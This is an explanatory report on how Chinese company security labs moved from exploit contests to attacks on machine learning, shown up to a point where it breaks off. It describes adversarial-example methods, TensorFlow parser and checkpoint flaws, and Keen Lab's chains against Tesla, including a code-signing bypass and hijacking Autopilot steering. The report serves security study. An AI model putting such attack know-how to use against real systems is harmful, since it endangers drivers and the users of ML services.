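# From Hacking to Attacks on Machine Learning: The Security Labs of Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba

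## Where the labs came from and the terms needed to follow their work

Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba are three of China's largest internet companies. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat, Baidu runs the country's best-known search engine, and Alibaba built its business on online shopping. During the 2010s each of them hired skilled hackers and set up security laboratories where they could work. The hackers' job was to find and report security flaws in phones, browsers, cars and other products, often made by other companies. From about 2017 some of these laboratories turned to machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They started with the software that runs trained models, moved on to the models themselves, and later took up language models, the systems behind chatbots. The best-known case dates from 2019,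 when Tencent's Keen Security Lab published attacks on Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in Tesla's cars.

### From hacker forums to company payrolls

China joined the global internet in 1994, and universities were among the few places where young people could easily get online. Groups of hackers known as red hackers, or Honkers, formed there and on web forums. Nationalism was part of the appeal. Between 1998 and 2001, groups such as the Honker Union, the Green Army and the China Eagle Union attacked targets in the United States, Taiwan and Japan. Formal security training barely existed, so members taught themselves, often by probing real systems.

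Thousands of people used the groups' forums, but small inner circles did most of the technical work. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, identified 40 influential figures from those circles in the study *Before Vegas*, and summarised their careers in RUSI's *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China's Cyber Ecosystem*. By the late 2000s the groups were breaking up, as leaders quarrelled and students graduated and needed jobs. In 2009 an amendment to the criminal law made it an offence to enter a computer without permission or to distribute hacking tools; arrests followed, and forums closed. Meanwhile the internet companies were growing fast. Some of the 40 founded security firms such as NSFOCUS and Knownsec, while others helped build the security teams at Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the equipment maker Huawei. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance then pushed Beijing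 to spend more on security. Members of the 40 later led Tencent's Keen and Xuanwu, two of the most important labs in this report.

Benincasa chose the 40 for their influence, so their careers are weak evidence of what became of the thousands of ordinary members. The 40 also took different paths. Wu Haibo, for example, came to run i-SOON, a contractor whose leaked files exposed its espionage work for the Chinese state.

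The labs also found talent through "capture the flag" contests, where players solve simulated break-ins for points. By the mid-2010s universities were fielding teams, and companies recruited from them. According to *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), many of the most distinguished alumni of 0ops, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's team, went to Keen Security Lab. From 2016, 0ops competed jointly with a Tencent team at the DEF CON hacker convention. Baidu helped set up a contest with Blue Lotus, Tsinghua University's team, in 2013 and 2014, and more than 2,500 people took part.

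### Keen Team and the Pwn2Own contest

Keen Security Lab began as an independent company. Wang Qi, also known as Daniel Wang, founded Keen Team in 2011 after working on security at Microsoft, according to a TechNode interview (2018). That date fits Threatpost's contest report *Keen Team of China Takes Down Safari and Flash at Pwn2Own* (March 2014), which described a team of eight that had been working for two and a half years. Black Hat's conference biography *Jiahong (James) Fang* lists Fang, another former Microsoft employee, as a co-founder, and The Hacker News' *The Keen Team* (2014) lists Lv Yiping as co-founder and chief operating officer of the parent company in Shanghai. Fang and several colleagues had earned information-security degrees at Shanghai Jiao Tong University before joining Microsoft, a more conventional start than the hacker forums.

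The team made its name at a contest called Pwn2Own, and three terms are needed to understand it. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone make it do what its owner does not intend. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker has not fixed, either because it does not know of the flaw or has not repaired it yet. Pwn2Own has been held every year in Vancouver since 2007. Contestants attack browsers, operating systems and other products that have all the latest updates, so they need zero-days to win. The organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, pays for each successful exploit and passes the flaws privately to the makers.

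Keen Team won the mobile edition of the contest in Japan in November 2013 by breaking into an iPhone's operating system, the first victory there for a Chinese group. The following March, in Vancouver, it attacked Apple's Safari browser. The first flaw it used was a heap overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. This let the team run its own code, but only inside the sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the machine. The team then used a second flaw, in the operating system, to escape the sandbox. Security researchers call such a sequence an attack chain. Chen Liang, who worked on the entry, told a Chinese newspaper that he spent two months alone in a rented house reading code and found a key vulnerability only two weeks before the contest.

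Longer chains became normal as browsers improved. In 2017 a team from the security company Qihoo 360 started from a web page in Microsoft's Edge browser, which was running inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is supposed to be sealed off from the real one. The team reached the host by using one flaw in Edge, one in the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system) and one in the virtual-machine software. The demonstration lasted 90 seconds and earned $105,000. Other chains at the contest gave attackers root access, meaning full control of a computer's operating system.

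Chinese teams' share of the prize money roughly shows how quickly they rose. In *From World Champions to State Assets*, Benincasa (2024) reports that a single Chinese team, Keen, won 13 per cent in 2014, and that the teams from Qihoo 360 and Tencent won nearly 80 per cent in 2017. All Chinese entrants together won 42 per cent in 2015 and 68 per cent in 2016.

The two end points need some correction. The 13 per cent is based on winnings of $115,000 out of $850,000, but a correction in Elmer-DeWitt (2014) raised the Safari prize and brought Keen's total to $137,500, or about 16 per cent. For 2017, *The Results* (Childs, 2017) gives the organiser's own daily figures. Qihoo 360 won $255,000, and Tencent's teams won $405,000 ($105,000 in the first post, $200,000 in the second and $100,000 in the third). Together they took $660,000 of the $833,000 that the organiser paid out, or 79 per cent. Including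 the $90,000 won by Chaitin, a Beijing start-up, the Chinese share was 90 per cent.

A company's share of prize money also depends on how many people it sends. Tencent entered at least five teams in 2017. Three won something, and another was disqualified for using flaws that the products' makers already knew about. Gorenc (2017), in *Pwn2Own 2017*, remarked that most contestants in earlier years had been individuals, whereas employers now backed several of the teams. The figures therefore reflect corporate investment as well as skill. They end in 2017 because Beijing kept Chinese teams out of foreign contests from 2018.

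By then Keen belonged to Tencent. Benincasa dates the takeover to after the 2014 contest in one passage and after the 2015 contest in another. Keen entered the 2015 contest with the team behind Tencent's PC Manager, a security program for desktop computers. In its own history, Keen Security Lab gives January 2016 as its founding date and describes itself as a transformed Keen Team. Vice reported that Keen's clients had included Microsoft and Google when it was an independent firm. The new lab's results were to go into Tencent's products instead, and its stated interests already included the security of internet-connected cars. It won again that autumn, taking $215,000 at the mobile contest. According to Zhejiang University (2016), the team included one of the university's graduates and one of its final-year students.

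### The labs and their main rival

Tencent alone had seven to ten security labs, including Keen, by Benincasa's estimate. Only some of them ever worked on machine learning.

| Lab | Company | Founded, or at work by | Best-known work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xuanwu Lab | Tencent | founded 2014 | Flaws in Microsoft and Apple products; later, language models and agents |
| Keen Security Lab | Tencent | founded January 2016, from Keen Team (2011) | Browsers, phones and cars, including Tesla's Autopilot |
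| Blade Team | Tencent | at work by 2018 | Flaws in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software |
| Zhuque Lab | Tencent | at work by 2020 | Attacks on AI models and agents |
| X-Lab | Baidu | at work by 2018 | Attacks on systems that detect and track objects |
| Alibaba Security, including its Turing Lab | Alibaba | at work by 2019 | Research on fooling image models; public contests |

The natural comparison for the Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba labs is Qihoo 360, an antivirus company founded in 2005 that had at least 19 research teams. According to Benincasa, between 2017 and 2020 those teams submitted almost 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities that Chinese researchers reported to Google's Android programme and 60 per cent of those reported to Microsoft, with Tencent in second place. Qihoo 360's researchers were at least as good as Tencent's at traditional security work. But Qihoo 360 had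 built its business on security software, whereas Tencent had built its on messaging and games, Baidu on search and Alibaba on shopping. Those three also had large machine-learning businesses to protect.

### Reporting a flaw

White hats, hackers who look for vulnerabilities in order to get them fixed, usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the maker and publish only after there has been time to fix it. Keen Security Lab did this with its work on Mercedes-Benz cars. The lab began the project in March 2020 and had proved its attack chains in an experimental setting by November. It first wrote to Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, on 21 December and handed over the findings three days later. Daimler's security team confirmed all of them on 15 January 2021, and the lab published its report that May.

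### Adversarial examples

Wang Qi approached machine learning as a hacker. In the TechNode interview, part of an article sponsored by his own contest, GeekPwn, he recalled asking whether he could "generate a dirty sample to confuse AI systems" and finding that small changes were enough to confuse simple ones. Machine-learning researchers had already been studying such samples for several years. They called them adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered or built to make a trained model give a wrong output.

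Christian Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search for one as an optimisation problem. In a simple form it reads:

minimise D(x, x + d) subject to f(x + d) ≠ y

Here x is the original input, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, and d is the change the attacker adds to it. D measures the distance between x and x + d, f is the model, and y is the correct label. The attacker wants the smallest change that makes the model wrong while keeping x + d a valid image. To force a particular mistake, the attacker instead requires f(x + d) = t, where t is the chosen wrong label.

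Solving this exactly is slow, but an attacker can take a shortcut by adapting a calculation used in training. When engineers train a model, they calculate how its error would respond to a slight change in each of its weights, the numbers it has learned, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. An attacker can hold the weights fixed, do the same calculation for the input's pixels, and adjust them to increase the error. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, moving every value by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction increased the error. In their example, which became the most famous in the field, an image classifier called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They then changed each value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image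 file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

They explained that small changes add up. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have an average size of m, moving every input value by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε × m × n. No value moves by more than ε, but the total shift grows with the number of values, and a modest colour image has about 150,000 of them.

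That calculation requires the model's weights, which makes it a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and has to work from the model's outputs or build the example on a different model and hope it also works on the target. The second method is called a transfer attack, and Szegedy and colleagues found that it often worked, even between networks with different designs or training data. In a physical attack, the attacker alters a real object or display, which reaches the model through a camera or other sensor. This is much harder than changing a file, because distance, angle and lighting erase changes as faint as the panda's. Physical attacks therefore often use an adversarial patch, a sticker or poster that changes only one region but changes it as strongly as necessary.

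Much of this would have felt familiar to someone from Keen or Qihoo 360. Finding a heap overflow and finding an image that a model wrongly labels a gibbon both mean searching for inputs that the designer did not foresee. Qihoo 360's Vulcan team specialised in fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed data and watching for a crash. An attacker who has a model's weights is in some ways better off, because they can calculate which direction to search in.

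Flaws in software and in machine learning models differ in how they can be repaired. A heap overflow comes from particular lines of code, and the exploit stops working once the maker rewrites them and users install the update. At Pwn2Own in 2017, several contestants pulled out at once after makers released patches the day before. Not all software flaws are so easy to fix. Chen Liang warned in 2014 that the second flaw in the Safari chain would be harder for Apple to fix because it came from the way the company had designed the system. But a model that mistakes a panda for a gibbon has no faulty line to rewrite. The error comes from the combined effect of millions of weights, the same ones that let the model recognise pandas.

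Retraining helps only partly. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for reading handwritten digits on adversarial examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4 per cent to 17.9 per cent. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2018) tested nine newly published defences and broke six completely and a seventh in part. Coordinated disclosure assumes that researchers can publish safely once the maker has finished a repair, but the repair of a learned weakness may never be finished.

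## Tencent Blade Team and the first reported bugs in TensorFlow

Tencent's Blade Team took the most direct approach to applying hacking to AI. It searched for ordinary programming mistakes in the software that loads and runs models, rather than attacking the models themselves. The software's maker can fix these mistakes like any other bug. In December 2017 the team announced that it had found a serious flaw in TensorFlow, Google's free software for building machine-learning systems. According to TechNode (2017), Blade had been reviewing TensorFlow's code and reported what it found to Google. Yang Yong, the head of the team, warned that a hacker could probably take control of a robot programmed with the vulnerable component.

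### How a picture or a model file becomes a threat

Google released TensorFlow in November 2015. Companies including Uber, Airbnb and Xiaomi came to use it, according to China Economic Review's *Tencent identifies weakness in Google AI system*. TensorFlow supplies code for tasks that most machine-learning programs share, such as opening pictures, multiplying large tables of numbers and building a network's layers. Developers can work on their own model without ever reading that code.

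Some of that code consists of parsers, which turn the bytes of a file into something a program can use. A picture file usually starts with a header that gives the width and height, and the parser uses those numbers to work out where each row of pixels begins. Whoever makes the file can put false numbers in the header, and if the parser doesn't compare them with the real length of the file, they can send it to the wrong part of the computer's memory. Security engineers therefore treat any file from a stranger as untrusted input.

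Model files need the same caution, because many developers download models that other people have built, and a parser has to read those files too. A TensorFlow model consists of a graph, which lists the calculations to perform, and usually a checkpoint, which stores the weights.

### Two of Blade's flaws

Google's advisory TFSA-2018-001 concerns TensorFlow's parser for the BMP image format. According to a public report on GitHub, the parser in version 1.4 did not check the header size, width or height. The report included a crash log for a test file whose header gave a width of 2,336 pixels, a height of 61,727 and three bytes of colour per pixel, or about 433 million bytes in total. BMP files normally store the bottom row first, so the parser tried to read the top row almost 433 million bytes past the start of the data. The program was not allowed to access memory there, so it crashed.

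This is an out-of-bounds read, so unlike the heap overflow that Keen Team used against Safari, it doesn't overwrite anything. It can still do harm if the false size is small enough that the read lands in memory the program owns, which might hold another user's data or the model's weights. NIST's *CVE-2018-21233 Detail* (2020), the entry in the American government's vulnerability database, lists memory disclosure as a possible result. To exploit this, an attacker would have to get back the decoded picture or something that preserved its contents. A service that returns only a label such as "cat" or "dog" would reveal very little.

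The victim also had to run a TensorFlow version older than 1.7.0 and open BMP files from outsiders. OSV's *CVE-2018-21233* (2020) rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, which is medium severity. The score is based on a serious leak and no disruption of service, but the GitHub report showed a crash and no leak.

The other flaw, TFSA-2018-004, was in the code that reads checkpoints. A checkpoint's meta file records the sizes of blocks of data. As GCVE's *GHSA-mw6v-crh8-8533* (2019) explains, an attacker could enter an enormous block size there. When TensorFlow added to it, the sum became too large for the space reserved for it and wrapped round to a wrong value, as an old car's mileage counter returns to zero. This is called an integer overflow. Later code used the size as a position in memory and could read outside the block. The attacker first had to persuade somebody to load the checkpoint.

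GitLab's *CVE-2018-7575* (2019) rates this flaw 9.8, or critical, which looks too high. That score means an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without any action by the victim, and could alter data as well as read it. But the only effect GitLab describes is an out-of-bounds read, which does not alter data.

### Were Blade's warnings justified?

Blade publicly claimed consequences much more serious than a crash or a leak. *Tencent Security Squad Finds Flaw in Google's AI Platform* (Dou, 2017) reports warnings that hackers could take over AI applications, steal designers' work and invade users' privacy. Tencent stated that "ordinary hackers" could carry out such attacks cheaply. Hu Po, who also led the team, repeated the takeover claim in the slides for a talk (Hu, *IoT + AI + 安全 =？*).

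The published flaws give some support to the fears about theft and privacy, since leaked memory could contain a model or personal data. The evidence for takeover is weaker and rests mainly on a flaw in the converter that prepares models for TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and small devices. OSV's *CVE-2018-8825* (2019) says the flaw could let an attacker run code locally, and Corgea, a security company, lists its severity as 8.8, or high. But Tencent classes it as an out-of-bounds read in its own list of discoveries. Another of Blade's flaws, in TensorFlow's XLA compiler, let a doctored configuration file crash the program or read its memory, according to OSV. None of these records describes anyone taking over a working robot or other product.

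Google responded to the general problem by telling developers, in an early version of TensorFlow's security policy, that models are programs and "need to be treated as such from a security perspective". A graph can contain instructions to read and write files or send data over the network, so an attacker who gets a victim to run a malicious graph doesn't need a bug. Yang's robot would still have been at risk from any hostile model even if Google had fixed every flaw that Blade reported. Google advised developers to run untrusted models in a sandbox.

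A checkpoint is a less clear case, because it holds values and the victim may be using their own graph. Google warned that even this could be unsafe. For example, a graph might contain a harmless branch and a dangerous one, and a value in the checkpoint might decide which runs.

Under the early policy, a bug that made TensorFlow read memory it didn't own counted as a vulnerability, so both of Blade's flaws qualified. Google's current policy for TensorFlow is narrower. It excludes attacks that need an untrusted model or checkpoint, so a new flaw like the checkpoint one, which was rated critical, would not count. A new flaw like the one in the BMP parser, rated medium, still would, because BMP is on a list of formats that Google considers safe to accept from strangers.

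Google's rule makes it clear who is responsible, but it protects only developers who know about it. In January 2025, Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) still warned that the contents of binary model files are hard to verify and recommended safer formats. The Zero Day Initiative's advisory *Tencent NeuralNLP-NeuralClassifier* (2025) describes a flaw in how one of Tencent's own AI programs loaded checkpoints. A malicious file could run code with root access once a user opened it, and Tencent issued a fix. Similar flaws have turned up in newer software for running language models, such as vLLM and Triton.

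### Qihoo 360's earlier study

Another Chinese team had looked for bugs of this kind before Blade. Earlier in 2017, *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined TensorFlow and two other popular toolkits, Caffe and Torch. Two of the four researchers worked at Qihoo 360. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and relied on 97 outside packages, while Caffe had about 127,000 lines and relied on 137.

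The team found dozens of flaws, and 15 received CVE numbers, the industry's catalogue numbers for vulnerabilities. All 15 were in outside packages, including 11 in OpenCV, an image-handling library that Caffe and Torch both used. Only two of the 15 affected TensorFlow. One was in numpy, a package for numerical work, where an empty list of values could cause an endless loop. The researchers exploited this flaw with a specially made sound file to freeze a sample TensorFlow program that recognised city noises. Blade, by contrast, mostly reported flaws in TensorFlow's own code.

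The OpenCV flaws were more dangerous, and one of them was again in code for reading BMP files. OpenCV set aside 1,024 bytes for a picture's palette, enough for 256 colours at four bytes each, but took the number of colours from the file without checking it, so a file with too many colours overflowed the space. Qihoo 360's team used this to write anywhere in memory and made a sample Caffe program open a remote shell, a command line through which an outsider can control the machine. The team had therefore demonstrated on Caffe the kind of takeover that Blade warned of for TensorFlow. The attack needed a program that accepted picture files from outside and used the unpatched version of OpenCV.

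Kang Li, one of the four, was a professor at the University of Georgia who had founded capture-the-flag teams and mentored Tsinghua's Blue Lotus. Li's slides for a conference talk, *Reverse Engineering AI Models*, show how exploiting a software bug differs from using an adversarial example. They start with a picture that a Caffe program labelled "French bulldog" with 51 per cent confidence. One doctored version of the picture crashed the program, another opened a shell, and a third made the program print "flying pig" with 98 per cent confidence. The attackers had invented that category, which they could do because they controlled the program's memory and could make it print anything, whereas an adversarial example can only push a model towards labels it already has.

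### Kang Li's case against the focus on adversarial examples

Li thought researchers were paying too much attention to weaknesses in models and too little to the software around them. The abstract of Li's talk at the AI Village, a machine-learning event at DEF CON, calls software bugs and missing input checks "much more severe than a weakness in a deep learning model" (AI Village's *Beyond Adversarial Learning*).

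This is convincing as a comparison of damage. A successful adversarial example produces a wrong answer, while a memory flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine, including the model and its users' data. An experienced hacker can also exploit a memory flaw without knowing any machine learning.

Software flaws are easier to repair, though, and developers had already fixed many of those in Xiao and colleagues' paper by the time it came out. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that malformed files are much less of a threat to a system that gets its images directly from a camera. An attacker can't easily introduce a false BMP header through the camera, but a sticker or a projected image can still reach the model that way. For a self-driving car, weaknesses in the model may therefore matter more than Li's comparison suggests.

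Some attacks fall between the two kinds. Most image models accept pictures of only one size, so the surrounding program shrinks each picture first, which discards much of its detail. Li's slides describe a "scaling attack", in which the attacker arranges the pixels so that the shrunken picture looks quite different from the original. The parser works correctly and the model correctly labels the shrunken picture, but the label doesn't match what a person sees in the original.

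Blade's researchers also considered attacks on the models themselves. Hu's slides list image and voice deception as problems with algorithms, separate from file-parsing flaws in the components. They also report a test in which altered pictures of traffic signs, still readable to a person, cut a leading network's accuracy from 99 to 50 per cent. But the team's TensorFlow work drew on older skills. Tencent credits six of the flaws to Bo Zhang and a hacker known as riusksk. Zhang had been finding bugs in Android and the Linux kernel. In 2015 and 2016 riusksk had reported flaws in the image-reading libraries libtiff, giflib and OpenJPEG, which was nearly the same work as searching TensorFlow's image parsers.

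### Who reported TensorFlow's flaws

Google publishes a table of security advisories for TensorFlow and credits whoever reported each flaw. In December 2020 it had 43 entries:

| Reported by | Entries |
|---|---|
| Qihoo 360 | 27 |
| Tencent's Blade Team | 7 |
| Google's own staff | 5 |
| Users on GitHub | 2 |
| Baidu | 1 |
| A security lab at Alipay, the payment service linked to Alibaba | 1 |

Teams at Chinese companies thus accounted for 36 of the 43. Blade's seven entries are the oldest in the table, and at the start of 2020 they were still seven of the ten recorded by then. Qihoo 360 overtook Blade within a year.

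The totals are a poor measure of skill or danger, because a harmless crash counts as much as a flaw that lets an attacker write to memory. They also depend on how Google divided up the reports. Three of Qihoo 360's entries concern a single function in TensorFlow Lite. Ten of its entries are labeled "variant analysis", which means searching for flaws related to a known one, and it is unclear whether Qihoo 360 or Google did the search. Without those ten, Qihoo 360 would have 17. Blade's total may also contain an overlap, since its one unnumbered entry covers version 1.4 and earlier, and the GitHub report on the BMP parser concerns version 1.4. The table excludes flaws in outside packages, so it omits the 15 from Qihoo 360's 2017 paper.

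The number of reported flaws also depended on how hard people were looking. stack.watch, a site that tracks published vulnerabilities, counts 35 for TensorFlow in 2020, 201 in 2021 and 164 in 2022. Better tools contributed to the rise. Xiao and colleagues had found that ordinary fuzzing worked badly on models, because almost every picture passes through the same layers of calculation and so runs the same code. By 2021 Li was directing security research at Baidu, where a team built a fuzzing tool for machine-learning software. Feng and Hu (2021), in *AIModel-Mutator*, reported that the tool had found at least four flaws in TensorFlow that could not be reached by calling TensorFlow's functions directly with test data. Baidu's researchers also reported many of the TensorFlow Lite flaws in that year's advisories.

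The count then fell to 22 in 2023 and one in 2024. Google's narrower definition of a vulnerability may account for part of that decline, so the drop is weak evidence that the code became much safer.

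## How Keen Lab took control of Tesla's Autopilot computer

Keen Security Lab came to machine learning through its work on connected cars, which began in 2015. By 2017 it had hacked Teslas twice using flaws in ordinary software. It then targeted the Autopilot ECU (APE), the onboard computer that processes camera images and issues driving commands. The access Keen gained there led to its better-known attacks on how Teslas detect rain and lane markings.

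### The 2016 attack

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units, or ECUs. Each runs one part of the car, such as the brakes or the doors, and they exchange short messages over shared wiring called a CAN bus. Engineers designed the CAN bus for a closed system, so an ECU will generally act on any correctly formed message, whoever sent it. In a Tesla, a gateway connects the CAN buses to an internal network that includes the central touchscreen, which has a web browser.

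In September 2016 Keen announced that it had reached the CAN bus through the browser without touching the car. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016), the target was an unmodified Model S with the latest software, and the attack worked whether the car was parked or moving. Nie, Liu and Du explained the steps in *Free-Fall*, a paper for the Black Hat conference the following July.

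Many Teslas connect automatically to the Wi-Fi network at the company's service shops and charging stations. Keen set up a fake network with the same name and sent the car's browser to a malicious page. The browser used an old version of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, and the researchers combined two WebKit flaws to run their own code. Keen Team had itself discovered one of the flaws, which dated from 2011.

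As in the team's Safari chain at Pwn2Own, the browser flaws only got the attackers into a restricted area. They escaped it through a Linux kernel flaw, public since 2013, that Tesla had not patched. This gave them root access to the central display.

The gateway had a maintenance login with a fixed password, which Keen found in the gateway's software. The researchers then replaced that software with a modified version. Tesla's only safeguard against this was a checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents to reveal accidental damage. Anyone who alters a file can calculate a new checksum, so it doesn't prove who made the file. The modified gateway let Keen send any message to any CAN bus, even while the car was moving.

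Keen's video showed the researchers braking a moving car, starting its wipers and opening its boot, as reported in Fortune's *Tesla Fixes Security Bugs After Claims of Model S 'White Hat' Hack* (2016). The paper described a more dangerous attack, in which the researchers could switch the stability-control unit into a maintenance mode at low speed, leaving the driver without power assistance for steering or brakes.

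Tesla sent out a fix over the air within ten days of Keen's report. The company called the risk to customers very low, because the browser had to be in use and the car had to be near a malicious hotspot. Nie and colleagues thought the hotspot was unnecessary, since a phishing link or a mistyped web address could bring a driver to the malicious page over mobile data. But the attack was hard to build. CISA's *Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability*, an advisory from the American government's cybersecurity agency, rates the gateway flaw 6.8 out of 10 and says an attacker would need a browser exploit, a way to gain higher privileges and custom firmware (the software stored in a device).

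### Getting past code signing in 2017

Tesla also introduced code signing. It uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature for each piece of software, and the car rejects software without a valid one. An attacker cannot recalculate the signature without the key, as they could with a checksum. Tesla also restricted the browser further and moved to a newer Linux kernel with better defences.

Keen got past code signing in less than a year without breaking the cryptography. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs* explains that the gateway would run an update file at start-up if it had a particular name and a correct checksum. The gateway was supposed to give a file that name only after verifying its signature, and it refused direct requests to use the name. Keen put a space in front of the name, which got it past this check, and the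 file system then dropped the space and stored the file under the reserved name. Like many of the bugs that Blade Team found in TensorFlow, this was a mistake in handling outside input.

This time Keen targeted a Model X. According to SecurityWeek's *Tesla Model X Hacked by Chinese Experts*, Keen unlocked the doors and boot of a parked car and controlled the brakes of a moving one. It also put on a light show with the headlights and taillights, which required control of several ECUs at once.

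Keen reported the attack to Tesla in June 2017, and Tesla released patches in July, before Keen made the attack public. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) told owners to check that they had version 8.1 (17.26.0) or later. Tesla, in which Tencent had bought shares that spring, praised the researchers but said the attack would have worked only if "very unlikely circumstances" had led a victim to malicious content in the car's browser. It knew of no customers who had been affected.

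Code signing made attacks harder, but Tesla's implementation remained a target. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 Gateway Firmware Signature Validation Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) describes another way to bypass the gateway's signature check, by exploiting poor error handling during updates. The attacker first needed privileged access to the car's infotainment system.

After the 2017 attack, Keen's team told Xinhua (2017), China's state news agency, that it would next "focus on the safety issue of self-driving modules."

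### From the display to the APE

Keen Lab had already broken into an Autopilot module. At Black Hat on 9 August 2018, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) presented *Over-the-Air*, which gave the technical details of the 2017 attack and added what they believed was the first demonstration of hacking such a module. The four presenters' biographies list reverse engineering, malware analysis, car networks, fuzzing and capture-the-flag contests, but none mentions machine learning.

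The attack again began in the browser, over Wi-Fi or mobile data. A flaw in WebKit let Keen run code, and a second flaw, in Nvidia's software for managing the graphics chip's memory, gave it root access to the central display. From there the researchers could reach the gateway and, through it, the ECUs that control the doors and lights. They could also attack the APE directly from the display, because both were on the car's internal network.

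The APE's program for installing updates accepted an instruction intended for use in the factory. Keen used this instruction to get a file containing a password, which let the researchers run commands on the APE with root access. Tesla fixed the flaw in mid-2017, less than a month after introducing it and about a year before Keen described it in public. Tesla also stopped using the contents of such files as passwords and prevented cars from going back to older software that still had the old flaws.

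Keen then found a different way to get root access to a later version, 2018.6.1, and used that access for the research it published in March 2019.

| Target | Software attacked | Tesla's fix | Keen's technical account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model S gateway | 7.1 (2.28.60 and 2.32.23) | 7.1 (2.36.31), 18 September 2016 | July 2017 |
| Model X gateway | 8.1 | 8.1 (17.26.0), July 2017 | August 2018 |
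| APE, through the factory instruction | 17.17.4 | mid-2017 | August 2018 |
| APE, through a later flaw | 2018.6.1 | 2018.24 | March 2019 |

Keen's 2019 paper includes a working exploit for the last flaw, which Tesla had already fixed. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, Keen's web post announcing the results, includes a statement from Tesla that it fixed "the primary vulnerability" in 2017 and issued another comprehensive update in 2018, both before Keen reported this research. The 2017 fix cannot have been enough, since Keen still got root access to 2018.6.1. If Tesla's dates are right, the 2018 update was not a response to Keen's report.

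### Inside the Autopilot computer

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the Autopilot computer, or APE, in a Model S 75 with version 2.5 of the Autopilot hardware. The board was Tesla's heavily customised version of Nvidia's PX2, a computer for automated driving. It had two Nvidia processors, one also called APE and the other APE-B, and a separate graphics chip to run neural networks. The main cameras and the graphics chip were connected only to the APE processor. Keen concluded that this processor did the real work and that APE-B was little more than a stand-in.

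A third processor, made by Infineon, was called the "lizard brain". It monitored messages on the CAN bus, controlled the fan and determined whether the other processors should be switched on. Driving commands from the APE also had to pass through it to reach the rest of the car.

Tesla had not encrypted the APE's firmware, so Keen could unpack it and examine the programs. They were still hard to understand, because Tesla had compiled them into machine code and removed most of the names that help programmers navigate it. Keen had to reverse engineer the programs, working out what they did from their machine code and behaviour. One data structure alone took up more than 400 megabytes. The researchers warned that their reconstruction might not match Tesla's actual design.

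Keen Lab traced how the car turns camera images into steering. Each camera frame, 1,280 by 960 pixels, goes into memory that several programs share. A program called "vision" removes a few lines that contain no picture and compresses the range of brightness to suit the neural networks. Keen Lab was surprised to find that a single large network does most of the remaining processing, including finding cars, other objects and lanes. Other code turns the network's output into a map of the car's surroundings, and a controller uses the map to plan the car's path. A program called "cantx" translates the plan into CAN messages and sends them to the lizard brain, which passes each one to the correct bus. Steering commands go to the electric power steering, which turns the wheels.

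### Steering with a gamepad

Keen could not immediately steer the car after gaining root access to the APE. A steering message contains the desired angle, a code for the type of control, a counter and a checksum. The counter rises by one with each message, so a receiver can detect a message that is out of sequence. The APE also recorded each message's time and had a second, private CAN bus as a backup. Keen found the checksum formula in the firmware and could then easily calculate the checksum. But the steering did not respond when Keen sent forged messages from the APE to the lizard brain, which Keen attributed to the counter, the timestamp and the backup bus.

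Keen solved the problem by inserting its own code into cantx, the program that sends the genuine messages. The code changed the angle at the point where cantx finishes a message, so the altered message kept the timestamp and counter that cantx had already supplied. Tesla's protections could catch transmission errors and crude forgeries, but not messages altered by an attacker who controlled the sender. Signing each message would not have helped either if cantx could get its messages signed, because the altered ones would also have received valid signatures.

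For the demonstration, Keen connected a gamepad to a mobile device by Bluetooth. The device turned the player's movements into steering messages, and cantx regularly fetched them over Wi-Fi or 3G. The APE sent back the current steering angle so the device could calculate the next command accurately.

How much control this gave depended on the driving mode:

- When the car was parked, Keen could turn the steering without limit.
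- When the driver shifted from reverse to drive, the APE behaved as if the car were parking itself, and Keen could steer at about 8 km/h.
- When the car was travelling at high speed under adaptive cruise control, Keen again reported no limit.

The last case is the most alarming, because adaptive cruise control manages the car's speed and normally leaves the steering to the driver. Keen also wrote that the steering could be compromised "by one chance" outside adaptive cruise control, but did not explain what this meant. It gave no figure for "high speed" and did not report whether a driver holding the wheel could resist.

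The practical danger was smaller than the video might suggest. An attacker had to complete the whole attack chain against a car with unpatched software and then stay connected to it. The Register's *FYI* (2019) noted that the person with the gamepad was sitting in the car's front seat. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, nevertheless called the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual".

### A laboratory inside the car

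Keen needed root access only to its own car to study Tesla's neural networks. The best account of how it used that access is *Too Good to Be Safe*, a later paper by Jing, Tang and other researchers at Keen and two universities, who worked on the same software version. They wanted to locate the camera picture going into lane detection and the result coming out of it in the graphics chip's memory.

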